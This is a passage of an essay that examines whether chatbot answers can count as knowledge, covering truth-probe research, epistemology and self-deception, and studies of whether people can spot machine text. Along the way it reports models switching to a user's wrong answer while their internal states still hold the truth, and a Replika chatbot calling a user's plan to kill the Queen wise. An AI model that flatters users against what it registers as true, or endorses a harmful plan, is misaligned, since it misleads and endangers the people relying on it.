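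Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed four small open models. In the one they studied most closely, which has 32 layers, a probe could tell true from false sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probe classified negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" backwards, so it was detecting something about the wording. By the middle layers it classified both kinds correctly. The signal was much less reliable for statements that took several steps to work out, such as counting how many of five listed cities are in Germany.

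*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes worked across a wider range of truths in a larger model. A probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. But these probes failed when the model gave way to a user, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers collected these cases by asking science questions, asking them again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and named an answer, and keeping those where the model switched to the user's choice. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on everything, including these cases, so the model's internal state still contained the information needed to identify the truth.

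Two findings are reasons not to read too much into this. When the researchers nudged the model's internal state along the most general truth signal, its answers got slightly worse, so the model may carry that signal without using it. Nudging along the narrower signals did favour correct answers. Also, a probe trained on fictional statements like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" worked on facts about the real world, which suggests that it may detect what people accept about a subject rather than what is true. The two are the same for cooked rice, but they differ on subjects where most of what people have written is wrong.

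The evidence is also mixed on whether models register their own uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models lack metacognition "entirely" and that a phrase like "I'm not sure" reflects no internal signal. Google DeepMind's *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) contradicts the first claim. When the researchers directly strengthened a model's internal confidence signals, it declined fewer questions, and when they weakened the signals, it declined more, so the signals helped determine whether it answered. This need not involve introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which the mechanism for recognising a familiar name appeared to operate separately from the one that retrieves facts about it. A model could then treat a name as familiar without being able to retrieve accurate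 facts about the person.

The complaint about wording has more support. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) counted expressions of hesitancy that it classes as performed rather than genuine, and found them about twice as often in text by language models as in text by human experts or non-experts. So even when a model has a usable signal of doubt, its "perhaps" and "it may be" can follow some other pattern. The claim that models have no relation to truth is false as it stands. Their relation to truth is uneven, strongest for widely stated facts and checkable mathematics, and Anna can't tell from the prose how strong it is.

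### A person with instruments and a model without

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about fluent text but reject the reasoning behind it. Their main objection is that it compares people and models unfairly. The person has a body, a history, colleagues, libraries and institutions that catch mistakes, while the model is considered without the search tools, instructions, interface, users and organisations that surround it in practice. An analysis set up this way is bound to find a gulf, because the setup creates much of it.

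They also think the stages are wrongly paired. Cutting text into tokens is not a poor version of seeing a room, just as moving a pen is not a poor version of interpreting the legal argument one writes with it. We can't learn whether the argument is sound by studying the pen. Similarly, explaining how a model generates a sentence doesn't settle what the sentence is worth once people have questioned, checked and acted on it.

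They think the comparison assumes that knowledge depends on what is inside the knower, such as beliefs, a grasp of causes and an ability to monitor doubt. They challenge this by drawing on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who argued that all thinking takes place in signs, and the Italian philosopher Carlo Sini, who treats knowledge as something practices produce. People have always known things through testimony, notation, archives and instruments. Astronomy could hardly do without telescopes, or medicine without databases, even though a telescope does not see and a database does not remember its past. Individuals also reason from mere correlations and are often too confident or not confident enough. Science is more dependable than scientists because others replicate and criticise their work.

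The system built around a model can therefore affect whether its answers count as knowledge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard document retrieval and similar additions as "partial mitigations rather than epistemic solutions", and warn that they may make answers more persuasive without making anyone responsible for them. Cabitza and Colombo imagine two clinicians using the same model. One just asks it a question. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict, and requires the clinician to countersign any statement before it enters the patient's record. The second system lets the clinician trace a claim, dispute it and take responsibility for it, even though the model is no more capable.

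They propose a broader concept, "epistemic schizologia", for the separation of knowledgeable-sounding text from the practices of evidence and criticism that could support it. Even a correct statement can have this problem, for example if it presents a contested interpretation as settled. They treat epistemia as one effect of this separation, which designers encourage when an interface makes a plausible draft look like a final result. They want interfaces that let users inspect sources and see gaps and disagreements, rather than a model that thinks more like a person.

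The reply shows that a model's lack of understanding doesn't prevent its answers from contributing to knowledge, but it applies less well to Anna's case. A telescope has a narrow purpose and astronomers know how it fails, while ChatGPT will answer any question in the same even tone. Nobody has to approve the answers Anna reads in the evening, and although her chatbot may offer links, she doesn't have to open them. She is using something close to the bare model that Cabitza and Colombo call an unfair object of comparison, and most of their remedies are for workplaces that can enforce them.

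### Reliability, safety and reasons

This dispute rests on an older one about what turns a true belief into knowledge. Reliabilists, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, say that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. On this view, you know there is a cup in front of you because your eyesight is good, even if you can't explain how vision works. Internalists say that the knower must also have reasons. If reliability is enough, Anna can gain knowledge from a sufficiently reliable chatbot, as she can from a textbook. But if she also needs reasons, an answer given without them isn't enough, whether it comes from a chatbot or a person.

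Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, tries to combine the two. One person may accept Pythagoras's theorem because mathematicians have proved it, and another because she has followed the proof. Hila reserves the highest standing, reflective knowledge, for the second, and argues that language models only transmit results for which other people once had reasons. But nobody can work through the reasons for everything. A commuter crosses a bridge without checking the engineer's calculations, and the engineer uses equations that others derived. Hila therefore argues that each person should master the reasons in their own field and check the reliability of their sources elsewhere. If chatbots are dependable, people may stop doing both, leaving few who know the reasons that everyone else relies on.

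Anna isn't a food scientist, so this standard allows her to take the answer about rice on trust, provided she has some grounds for thinking the source reliable. A food inspector who did the same at work would be failing at the job.

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) gives a different reason why reliability is not enough. He grants that chatbots are mostly accurate but argues that they are not safe, meaning that their answers could easily have been false. He compares them to a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it very nearly fail to open on every jump. No sensible person would trust it, whatever its record. He makes the same point with a lottery ticket. If you conclude from the odds alone that your ticket has lost, you are almost certainly right, but you don't know it, because you would have been wrong if a few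 balls had fallen differently. If you read the result in a careful newspaper, you do know, even though the newspaper may misprint a result more often than a given ticket wins.

Pritchard classes chatbots with the flawed parachute because they can produce a fabrication as readily as a fact. His evidence is that they usually withdraw a false claim as soon as the user objects, which he thinks neither an honestly confused speaker nor a determined liar would do. He also argues that chatbots can't be trusted in the way a person can, because that requires an informant who believes what they say. His example is a schoolteacher who teaches evolution well but privately rejects it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but they would feel betrayed if they found out. In his view, a chatbot neither believes nor disbelieves what it says.

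The argument from safety is persuasive for obscure questions but much less so for common ones. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for a little-known birthday, it could give a different wrong date each time. Thousands of texts agree that Paris is in France, and a current model could not easily say otherwise. Whether Anna's belief is safe therefore depends on how we describe her method. It may be safe if her method is "believing what ChatGPT says about widely documented facts", but not if it is "believing whatever ChatGPT says". Pritchard overlooks this difference because he assesses generative AI as a whole. A quick retraction also does not prove that a model is unconcerned with truth. The models that Ying and colleagues tested abandoned answers to suit a user even though their internal states still carried the relevant information. Neither objection undermines Pritchard's practical conclusion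 that people can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if they check its answers against something independent.

### Deciding whom to believe

Anna would not need to check everything if she could tell when to trust the answers. Magnus examines five methods people use to judge unfamiliar sources and finds that each fails with chatbots. One is to rely on a source's authority, but he thinks that nothing indifferent to truth can have authority. Another is to consider whether the source writes like an expert. This is a fair sign in people, who tend to pick up the jargon along with the subject, but language models learn the jargon regardless.

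Readers can also judge an answer by whether it is plausible in itself. This helps them reject absurd answers. When asked about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, ChatGPT credited it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, though the name alone shows that two of the three are wrong. Plausibility is a weaker reason to accept an answer, because a chatbot may word a guess and a report the same way. Another method is to test a source on what one already knows and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. This is reasonable with a human expert, whose competence is unlikely to end exactly where the questioner's does. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain a related, much-discussed argument quite well and then go badly wrong on the thesis.

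The last method is to consult several sources. Asking the same chatbot again adds little, and if Anna is going to look at other sources anyway, Magnus wonders why she should start with the chatbot. His examples come from 2023, and this objection has weakened the most since then, because a chatbot that searches the web can now be a quick way to find other sources. The problem with testing a chatbot on familiar topics remains, because a model's accuracy still varies with how well its training text covered a topic, and users seldom know that.

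*A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, reaches a similar result by applying Goldman's advice for laypeople facing experts who disagree. Goldman suggests considering factors such as an expert's track record, interests and reputation among other experts. These are hard to assess for a chatbot when companies don't disclose what the model was trained on. A specialist can vouch that most instruments are working properly, but no one can vouch for a chatbot's answers in general, which leaves what the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, cited in the paper, calls an "epistemic responsibility gap".

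### The same answer from a doctor and from a chatbot

Anna's father takes torasemide, the diuretic from the care robot test, and his back hurts. Anna asks his doctor whether he can take ibuprofen. The doctor says no, because the two drugs interact dangerously. That evening she asks ChatGPT the same question and gets the same answer, with the same reason.

In each case she has a true belief and a reason she can repeat but cannot judge, because she knows no pharmacology. An internalist who requires her to understand the grounds for her belief must say that she lacks knowledge both times. ChatGPT might even do better by this standard, because it will keep explaining for as long as she likes. A reliabilist will say that she knows both times, provided that ChatGPT is reliable about common drug interactions.

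The doctor's answer and ChatGPT's differ in their backing. The doctor believes the answer and has the father's notes, which show a kidney problem that Anna forgot to mention. ChatGPT has only what she typed, unless it prompts her for more. The doctor trained under people who tested this sort of knowledge, and can lose a licence for careless advice. If the answer is wrong, Anna can go back to someone who has to account for it. The chatbot's answer also draws on people who had reasons for what they wrote, the pharmacologists whose findings reached its training text, but it may not lead her to them.

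By Pritchard's standard, she has knowledge if the warning comes from her doctor, but not if it comes only from ChatGPT. If the leaflet in the ibuprofen packet carries the same warning, she would then know, because she would have independent support from a text that a manufacturer and a regulator are answerable for. Like most patients, she still couldn't explain the interaction to a pharmacist.

If Anna doesn't check the leaflet, her father comes to no harm, because the chatbot's answer was right. The difference between the chatbot and the doctor would matter if she asked about a rarer drug and got a wrong answer in the same assured wording. The doctor might have looked that drug up or admitted to being unsure. If Anna had got used to believing whatever appeared on the screen, she would have no reason to doubt the chatbot's answer.

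## What self-trust and self-deception are, and how reliance could damage them

Anna relied on herself even when she took ChatGPT's word about her father's ibuprofen. She trusted her eyes to read the screen, her memory of his other drug's name, and her judgement that ChatGPT was worth asking. The critics' last claim is that chatbots distort this self-trust and encourage people to deceive themselves. These are different kinds of damage, because people can misjudge their abilities without wanting to, and can believe a comforting falsehood about their marriage even if they judge their abilities well.

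### Why nobody can do without self-trust

Suppose Anna wonders whether her memory is reliable. She can check it against her diary, but then she relies on her eyesight to read the entries and on her reasoning to compare them with what she remembers. She can test those too, but only by using some faculty she hasn't yet tested. In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), the philosopher Richard Foley concludes that we can't guarantee that an inquiry is reliable without assuming what we set out to prove. Anyone who inquires therefore starts with some trust in themselves. Keith Lehrer accepts this circularity in *Self-Trust* (1997) and compares it to an arch. A person's acceptance that they are worthy of their own trust is the keystone, which both supports the other stones and is supported by them.

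Trusting other people requires self-trust. To trust the doctor about drugs, Anna has to trust her own judgement that the doctor knows about them. Foley adds that self-trust gives her a reason to trust others. Most of her opinions came from other people, whose faculties are much like hers, so it would be inconsistent to trust herself and give them no credit at all. This argument applies only partly to chatbots, because although ChatGPT learned from what people wrote, it doesn't produce sentences the way Anna does.

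Linda Zagzebski goes further in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), arguing that self-trust can require deference. If I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working the matter out myself, I should believe the authority. Zagzebski has human authorities in mind, but if her principle extends to chatbots, deference alone doesn't show that someone's self-trust is damaged. For example, Anna may be exercising self-trust when she defers to ChatGPT about a common drug, provided she has good grounds for thinking it more reliable than she is.

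In *Self-Trust, Autonomy, and Self-Esteem* (1993), Trudy Govier compares self-trust to trust in a friend. Self-trust includes a belief that one is competent and means well, and a willingness to rely on oneself and accept the risk. A person can have one without the other. Anna might rate her judgement of a vaccine story highly but be unwilling to act on it until she has asked ChatGPT, and a questionnaire about confidence would not measure that unwillingness.

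### Too much self-trust and too little

Chatbots could make people trust themselves too much. If Anna explains several vaccine stories to her friends with ChatGPT's help, she may come to feel that the explanations were hers and that she is good at this. Praise could have the same effect. Leuenberger points out in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that people who get laughs come to think of themselves as funny, and then asks what happens when the reaction comes from an AI companion.

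Chatbots could also make people trust themselves too little. After a year of reading a chatbot's polished paragraphs, Anna may find her own first thoughts clumsy and stop offering them. She might also get fewer chances to learn that her judgement is good. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) imagine assistants that choose a dish at a new restaurant or an outfit for a date before the user has decided. Someone who lets an assistant choose every time doesn't find out how well she would have chosen.

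Lower confidence is not always harmful. Strahovnik and Centa Strahovnik (2025), in *Talking and Thinking with AI*, count intellectual humility among the virtues that chatbots can affect. Someone who has become worse at a task ought to be humbler about it. Suppose Anna is 70% confident on average and gets 70% of questions right by herself. Two years later, she gets only 55% right. If she is still 70% confident, she has become overconfident by 15 percentage points, although her self-trust hasn't changed. If her confidence has dropped to 55%, her self-trust is lower but well calibrated. She trusts herself too little only if her confidence has dropped below 55%, say to 40%.

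The two predictions therefore need different evidence. To show that using a chatbot's answers inflates self-trust, researchers have to ask people how well they would do alone and then test them alone. Evidence that chatbots make people doubt themselves too much has to come from people who underrate answers they reached unaided, abandon correct ones, or pay to consult a chatbot when they would have done as well without it. Interviews alone can't show whether someone's self-doubt is mistaken. An average over all users could hide both effects, since some people's inflated confidence would offset others' unwarranted doubt.

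### Deceiving oneself on purpose

A natural way to model self-deception is as ordinary lying in which one person is both liar and victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out two paradoxes that follow from this model. As the liar, a self-deceiver would have to disbelieve what she believes as the victim. She would also have to trick herself without noticing, because a trick doesn't work on someone who can see how it is done.

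Philosophers who hold that self-deception is intentional usually explain how it is possible by dividing the person. One way is to divide her over time. For example, an official destroys the records of her illegal dealings and forges diary entries, counting on her poor memory, and a year later the diary convinces her that she was never involved. But much self-deception happens too fast for this. Donald Davidson instead divides the mind at a single moment. His account requires only a boundary between conflicting attitudes, not a second agent inside the person. In one example, a Nazi official recognises that his actions implicate him in serious evil, and this recognition moves him to persuade himself otherwise. The boundary separates the painful belief from the comforting one it helped to produce.

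### Self-deception as motivated bias

Alfred Mele thinks that comparing self-deception to lying creates both paradoxes, and that we should drop the comparison. *Real Self-Deception* (Mele, 1998) uses "deceive" in its loosest sense, to cause a false belief. Mele once told his son that the son's keys were on the desk, which he wrongly believed himself, so in this sense he deceived his son without meaning to. Self-deceivers likewise don't have to know the truth or plan anything. They want something to be true, and that desire biases how they treat the evidence.

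Defenders of the intentional view object that people want many things to be true without coming to believe them, and that an intention would explain why only some desires bias belief. In *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, Mele (2012) replies by drawing on a theory of how people test everyday beliefs. He describes two thresholds of evidence, one for accepting a hypothesis and one for rejecting it. Each depends on how much the person wants to avoid wrongly accepting or rejecting the hypothesis, and on how much effort further checking takes. People demand less evidence for a belief if wrongly accepting it would matter little to them. This can lead to unpleasant beliefs as well as pleasant ones. A jealous husband who dreads being fooled may conclude on thin evidence that his wife is unfaithful, although he wants her to be faithful.

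Mele gives six conditions that are together sufficient for self-deception. The first four are from his original list, and he added the last two in 2012. An example makes them easier to follow. Ben, a history student, asks ChatGPT for an essay on why Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, in 1846. ChatGPT writes most of it. Ben adds an introduction, changes some words and reads the result twice. His flatmate then asks why repeal split the Conservative Party. Ben can't answer, although the essay explains it. He goes to bed believing that he understands the essay.

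1. *The belief is false.* Ben's is false if he can't explain the argument with the text closed. If he can, he is not self-deceived, however little of the essay he wrote.
2. *The person treats relevant evidence in a motivationally biased way.* Ben blames his silence on tiredness because he wants to have understood. He would have drawn a different conclusion about a classmate.
3. *This treatment causes the belief, and not by a fluke.* Ben's excuse leads straight to his belief. Suppose instead that his bias had led him to boast to his tutor, who mixed him up with another student and assured him that he understood the essay. The bias would then have caused the belief only by accident.
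4. *The evidence the person has supports the opposite more strongly.* Ben has failed to answer a basic question, and he knows who wrote the essay. On the other side he has only the feeling that it read easily.
5. *The person consciously believes there is a significant chance that the belief is false.* Ben thinks that he may well be caught out in tomorrow's seminar.
6. *The person reaches the belief by reflective, critical reasoning and wrongly regards that reasoning as properly directed.* Ben went through the essay asking whether each paragraph made sense. That tested the essay, but it didn't test Ben.

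Ben is self-deceived if he meets all six conditions, but he could also be self-deceived without meeting them all. Mele says that the evidence condition, for instance, is not necessary. If Ben had avoided his flatmate and everyone else who might quiz him, the evidence he had might have favoured his belief, but only because he had taken care not to collect more. Mele would still call him self-deceived. Desire could also influence Ben's belief in other ways that Mele describes. He might take having to reread a paragraph four times as a sign of deep engagement, or he might dwell on the introduction, which he did write.

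The theory of costly mistakes suggests how a chatbot could encourage self-deception without saying anything false or flattering. If Ben wrongly decides that he doesn't understand the essay, he loses an evening to extra reading, but if he wrongly decides that he does, nothing happens until the exam, because the essay is good enough to hand in either way. If he had written it himself, his confusion would probably have shown and lowered his mark. If this explanation is right, students who expect an oral exam on their essays should be less prone than other students to overestimate their understanding.

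### What else could explain Ben's belief

In *Self-Deception*, Van Leeuwen (2013) stresses that self-deception is not just a result of stupidity or lack of information. Ben could hold the same false belief for reasons unrelated to what he wants.

| Explanation | What happened to Ben | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something else misled him | ChatGPT told him that he had mastered the topic, and he had no reason to doubt it | He drops the belief once he learns that ChatGPT had no basis for saying so |
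| Overconfidence | He mistook easy reading for understanding | He makes the same mistake about essays that don't matter to him |
| Forgetting the source | He remembers one of ChatGPT's arguments as his own idea | He also claims ideas that he has no wish to own |
| Self-deception | He explained away his failure because he wanted to have understood | The mistake grows with how much he wants to have understood |

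The explanations can overlap. Mele notes that people tend to notice vivid information and to look for confirmation of whatever idea they are testing, even when they don't care about the result. A fluent essay on the screen is more vivid than a vague sense of having missed something. Desire can strengthen these tendencies, so a motivated mistake may start from an unmotivated bias.

*Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) describes users as active participants in their own deception, who may fill the gaps in an interface with their own social expectations. It expresses the hope that recognising this will give users back some control. But users can take part in their deception without deceiving themselves, for example by treating a chatbot as a person out of habit, without wanting it to be one.

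An experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda shows how researchers can detect motive. As Mele describes it, 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Heavy and light consumers differed much less among the men, whom the article did not threaten. When another article described only a modest danger, the women who were heavy consumers were just as convinced as the rest. Since everyone in the first study read the same text, the threat is a plausible explanation for the doubts of the women who consumed a lot. A similar experiment could give students like Ben the same chatbot essay to read, but give only some of them a strong reason to want to understand it.

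Critics of chatbots have shown that users can be misled, as were the lawyers who cited invented cases. Researchers can measure overconfidence directly in laboratory experiments, and they can check for forgotten sources by asking people later which ideas were theirs. The philosophers who claim that chatbot users deceive themselves offer definitions and examples, but nothing like Kunda's comparison. They have shown only that such self-deception could happen, and some of their examples are disputable even on that point.

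### Comfort from a machine

In *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked by a chatbot?*, Kaczmarek imagines a man who spends several days exchanging messages with a chatbot that plays his girlfriend. Although he is aware that it is only a program, he lets its professed adoration ease his loneliness and make him feel more attractive. Kaczmarek's journal article, *Self‐Deception in Human–AI Emotional Relations*, treats this as self-deception in which desires bias beliefs, so it fits Mele's theory rather than Davidson's.

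Kaczmarek argues that even harmless self-deception goes against a duty to try not to be wrong about ourselves and the world, although other values can outweigh that duty. Whether the man is to blame is a separate question, which depends on factors such as his emotional and intellectual capacities and his reasons for seeking comfort. He may be right to tell himself that he shouldn't settle for a simulation, but a stranger isn't entitled to tell him that.

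The man could be deceiving himself even though he knows what he is talking to. In Kaczmarek's example, people who don't want to be lonely may convince themselves that they aren't. That belief is about themselves, so knowing all about the bot doesn't protect them from it. But the man may also have no false belief and simply be enjoying a fiction, as Mallory thinks most chatbot users are. Kaczmarek acknowledges that we need more research to find out how many users deceive themselves and how many are knowingly playing a role.

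Loneliness is a difficult example because it is partly a feeling, so if the conversations make the man feel less lonely, he may be right that he is less lonely. The argument is more convincing when he concludes that he is attractive, since a companion designed to express adoration for its user would have done so whatever he was like. The defence that he is only pretending also depends on which theory of self-deception is correct. Some philosophers, including Tamar Gendler, analyse self-deception as a kind of pretence, and on their view the man could be deceiving himself without strictly believing anything false.

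*I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 essay from 4TU.Ethics, argues that teaching people how chatbots work will not protect them from harmful attachment. It accepts that this knowledge is necessary, but holds that the trouble often comes from what people want. The essay begins with Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew what ELIZA was. Its title echoes the French psychoanalyst Octave Mannoni's phrase for people who cling to a belief while knowing better.

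The secretary may only have wanted privacy, so that example is weak evidence for this. If Mele is right that desire produces self-deception by changing how people treat evidence, then knowing more about the evidence can make self-deception harder. A man who understands that his chatbot companion would express adoration for any user will find it harder to count that adoration as proof of his charm. Mele also cites research suggesting that people have some control over some sources of bias. The essay is right that knowledge is not enough, but this doesn't settle how much it helps. Many mistakes about chatbots, such as trusting an invented date, also involve no attachment.

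### Illusions of competence

Ben is mistaken about his own ability. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, describe another mistake of this kind, which they call "autonomy self-deception". They start from Kant's call to use one's own reason, but they hold that people can think for themselves and still rely on others. In their account, autonomy comes in degrees. Autonomous people typically work things out for themselves, trust others with good reason, form beliefs in ways that don't bypass their own competence, and believe conscientiously.

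One example is Agnes, who uses the writing tool Grammarly. At nine years old she has very little autonomy in using it, but as a professional editor she has a great deal, because she is competent to judge its suggestions. The same program can therefore increase one user's autonomy and reduce another's. Autonomy self-deception occurs when people keep up an illusion of competence while becoming dependent on a tool.

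This describes a real danger, but "self-deception" may be the wrong name for it. Someone can be dependent and overrate her own competence without having any motive to do so. If Agnes thinks she spells well because her Grammarly-corrected work contains no mistakes, she is drawing a natural conclusion from misleading evidence. It would begin to look like self-deception if she suspected the truth and avoided writing by hand so as not to find out. A researcher couldn't tell these two cases apart just by taking Grammarly away and counting her spelling mistakes, because Agnes would do badly in both.

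### Hallucinating with a chatbot

People usually say a chatbot hallucinates when it gives them false information. Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; journal version 2026) argues that users can also hallucinate together with a chatbot. She uses "hallucinate" loosely, and most of her examples concern false beliefs and memories rather than false perceptions.

Osler's argument begins with distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can be spread across a person and their tools. Andy Clark and David Chalmers give the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the address of a museum in his notebook. They count the notebook as part of his memory. Osler thinks a tool becomes more fully part of someone's thinking as they use it more, trust it more and personalise it. She imagines Otto using a chatbot that remembers his past conversations. When he asks for his favourite places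 in New York, it includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" that doesn't exist, and Otto searches Manhattan for a place he seems to remember. Osler considers the chatbot's error part of Otto's own remembering.

Osler is more interested in errors that begin with the user. Jaswant Singh Chail told his Replika chatbot that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called the plan wise, and on Christmas Day 2021 he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler argues that the chatbot served both as a tool for developing his plans and as a companion that seemed to share his reality. Unlike a notebook, it could appear to agree with his plan as well as store it. The companion role matters because people check with one another what is real, for example by asking whether someone else can also hear a ringing sound.

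Not everyone accepts that a notebook or a chatbot can be part of someone's mind. If Otto only consults his notebook, a false entry misleads him in a fairly ordinary way. Osler anticipates this objection and replies that the effects on people's memories and self-image matter whichever description is right. That reply is reasonable, but it means giving up the idea that the hallucination literally belongs to both the person and the chatbot.

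We can also learn little about self-deception from Chail's case, because the psychiatric assessment after his arrest found that he was suffering from psychosis, and nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot. Osler gives a more ordinary example that fits better, in which someone tells a chatbot only part of the story after a break-up and comes away confirmed in the belief that they were the wronged partner. Mele would call this selective evidence-gathering, because the user wanted a particular answer and, perhaps without noticing, left out whatever might have prevented it.

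Osler doubts that better design will solve this. A chatbot has little information about a user's life beyond what the user tells it. When she asked Claude how to recover an inheritance that her mother was hiding in a Swiss vault, it accepted the story and offered advice. Companies also have little reason to discourage such conversations. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports her view that making chatbots less agreeable would reduce profits. But a chatbot can withhold judgement without having the facts, just as a counsellor who has met only one half of a couple doesn't have to agree with everything the client says. It could ask how the former partner would describe the break-up, or decline to say who was in the wrong.

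## Experiments on whether people can tell machine text from human text and true answers from false

The critics' second claim is that Anna cannot tell a chatbot's answers from human knowledge. This involves two abilities, recognising who wrote a text and judging whether it is true. Both are easier to test than self-deception, because experimenters know who wrote each text and which statements are true.

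In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants judged whether machine-written texts were true and whether a machine had written them. They recognised a machine as the author of 44.6% of the truthful texts and 58.6% of the fake ones, when guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 65.8% of the truthful texts and 75.1% of the fake ones as true or false. Overall, they were right about truth roughly 70% of the time but did little better than chance on authorship. They may have treated a false story as a sign that a machine wrote it. Anna would probably do worse than 70%, since disinformation is often easier to recognise than an invented court case in an otherwise sensible answer.

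### Guessing who wrote it

Many experiments on authorship derive from a proposal by the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1950 he suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a person who communicates only in writing can reliably tell a machine from a human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test on two separate groups. Each participant exchanged messages simultaneously with another participant and one of four programs for five minutes, then said which was human. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked Weizenbaum's ELIZA 23% of the time.

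Without that instruction, participants picked GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time. This condition is closer to Anna's situation, because ChatGPT doesn't normally pretend to be a person. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones credits well-prompted models with the "tone, directness, humor and fallibility" of people. A model can apparently do better on this test by seeming to know less, so the test is a poor measure of whether people can judge answers.

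Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish. They expected it to fail because models train on far less Finnish than English. Thirty-six judges put their own questions to two hidden respondents, one human and one machine, and read the answers side by side. In their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers count this as a pass for the model, but with so few judges the result is also compatible with a real ability to be right about two times in three. Judges who relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right. Looking for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, worked slightly better.

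Recent tests of whether models can pass as human have had mixed results. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models talked in mixed groups, and participants only sometimes mistook a model for a person.

People were using misleading cues to identify machine text before ChatGPT existed. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed 4,600 people profiles for job seekers, dating-site users and Airbnb hosts, some written by people and some by language models of the time. In the three main experiments, participants correctly judged whether a person or a model had written a profile 50 to 52% of the time, and neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped much. They took grammatical mistakes and long words as signs of a machine, though both were more likely to come from people. Talk of family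 also misled them, because they took it as a sign of a person when it was no more common in human profiles.

A rule that flagged only nonsensical or repetitive profiles would have been right 58.8% of the time, so the texts did contain some usable clues. Misleading clues were also easy to exploit. Participants took 65.7% of machine-written profiles for human when these were selected for features people trust, compared with 51.7% of profiles written by people. Reliance on ChatGPT can't explain the poor results, because this work predates it.

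Later studies found similar results for other kinds of writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people rated the authorship of machine-written and human-written news practically the same, even when small open models wrote the machine text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which readers judged the authorship of poems correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

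### Frequent users who can tell

Some people detect machine text very well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine readers to judge non-fiction articles. Half came from publications such as the New York Times, and a model had written the other half from the same headlines. Four of the readers rarely or never used chatbots for writing. They recognised 56.7% of the machine-written articles but also mistook about half of the human ones for machine text, and they rated their confidence at about four out of five. The other five readers, who often used chatbots for writing, recognised 92.7% of the same machine-written articles and rarely mistook a human one for machine text.

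These five went on to judge 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. They had no training or feedback, and they stayed accurate even when the researchers had a model paraphrase its text or write more like a human. They looked for formulaic sentences, vaguely optimistic endings, and words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial".

The heaviest chatbot users were the best at telling machine text from human text, which counts against the idea that exposure to chatbot prose dulls people's sense of the difference. They seem to have learned this skill by working with a lot of machine text.

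We can't generalise from five readers to all frequent users, especially since the researchers found one excellent detector first and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. They may have been unusually attentive readers all along. Their skill can also go out of date. One of them had recognised at least 86.7% of the articles in each earlier round, but recognised only 16.7% when the researchers switched to a newer model, o1-pro. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, how often people used chatbots made no consistent difference to their accuracy. Perhaps the skill comes from editing machine prose rather than from reading an answer and closing the window, as Anna does. Even if she learned to recognise ChatGPT's style, that wouldn't help her judge whether an answer about how long rice keeps is true.

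### Judging whether an answer is right

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* found that people overrated models' answers, and also measured how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 exam or trivia questions, each with a model's answer and an explanation of it, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers then computed how often a participant rated a correct answer as more likely to be right than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants who saw the models' usual explanations scored 59 to 60%, while the same measure applied to the models' own internal probabilities gave 75 to 78%. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' useful information about which answers were doubtful.

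Participants trusted answers more when the explanation was long (about 115 words for GPT-3.5) than when it was short (about 34), but they became no better at telling which answers were correct. Across the models, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with replies of about nine words that gave only an answer and a degree of certainty. Participants seem to have taken an explanation's length as a sign of competence, regardless of its content.

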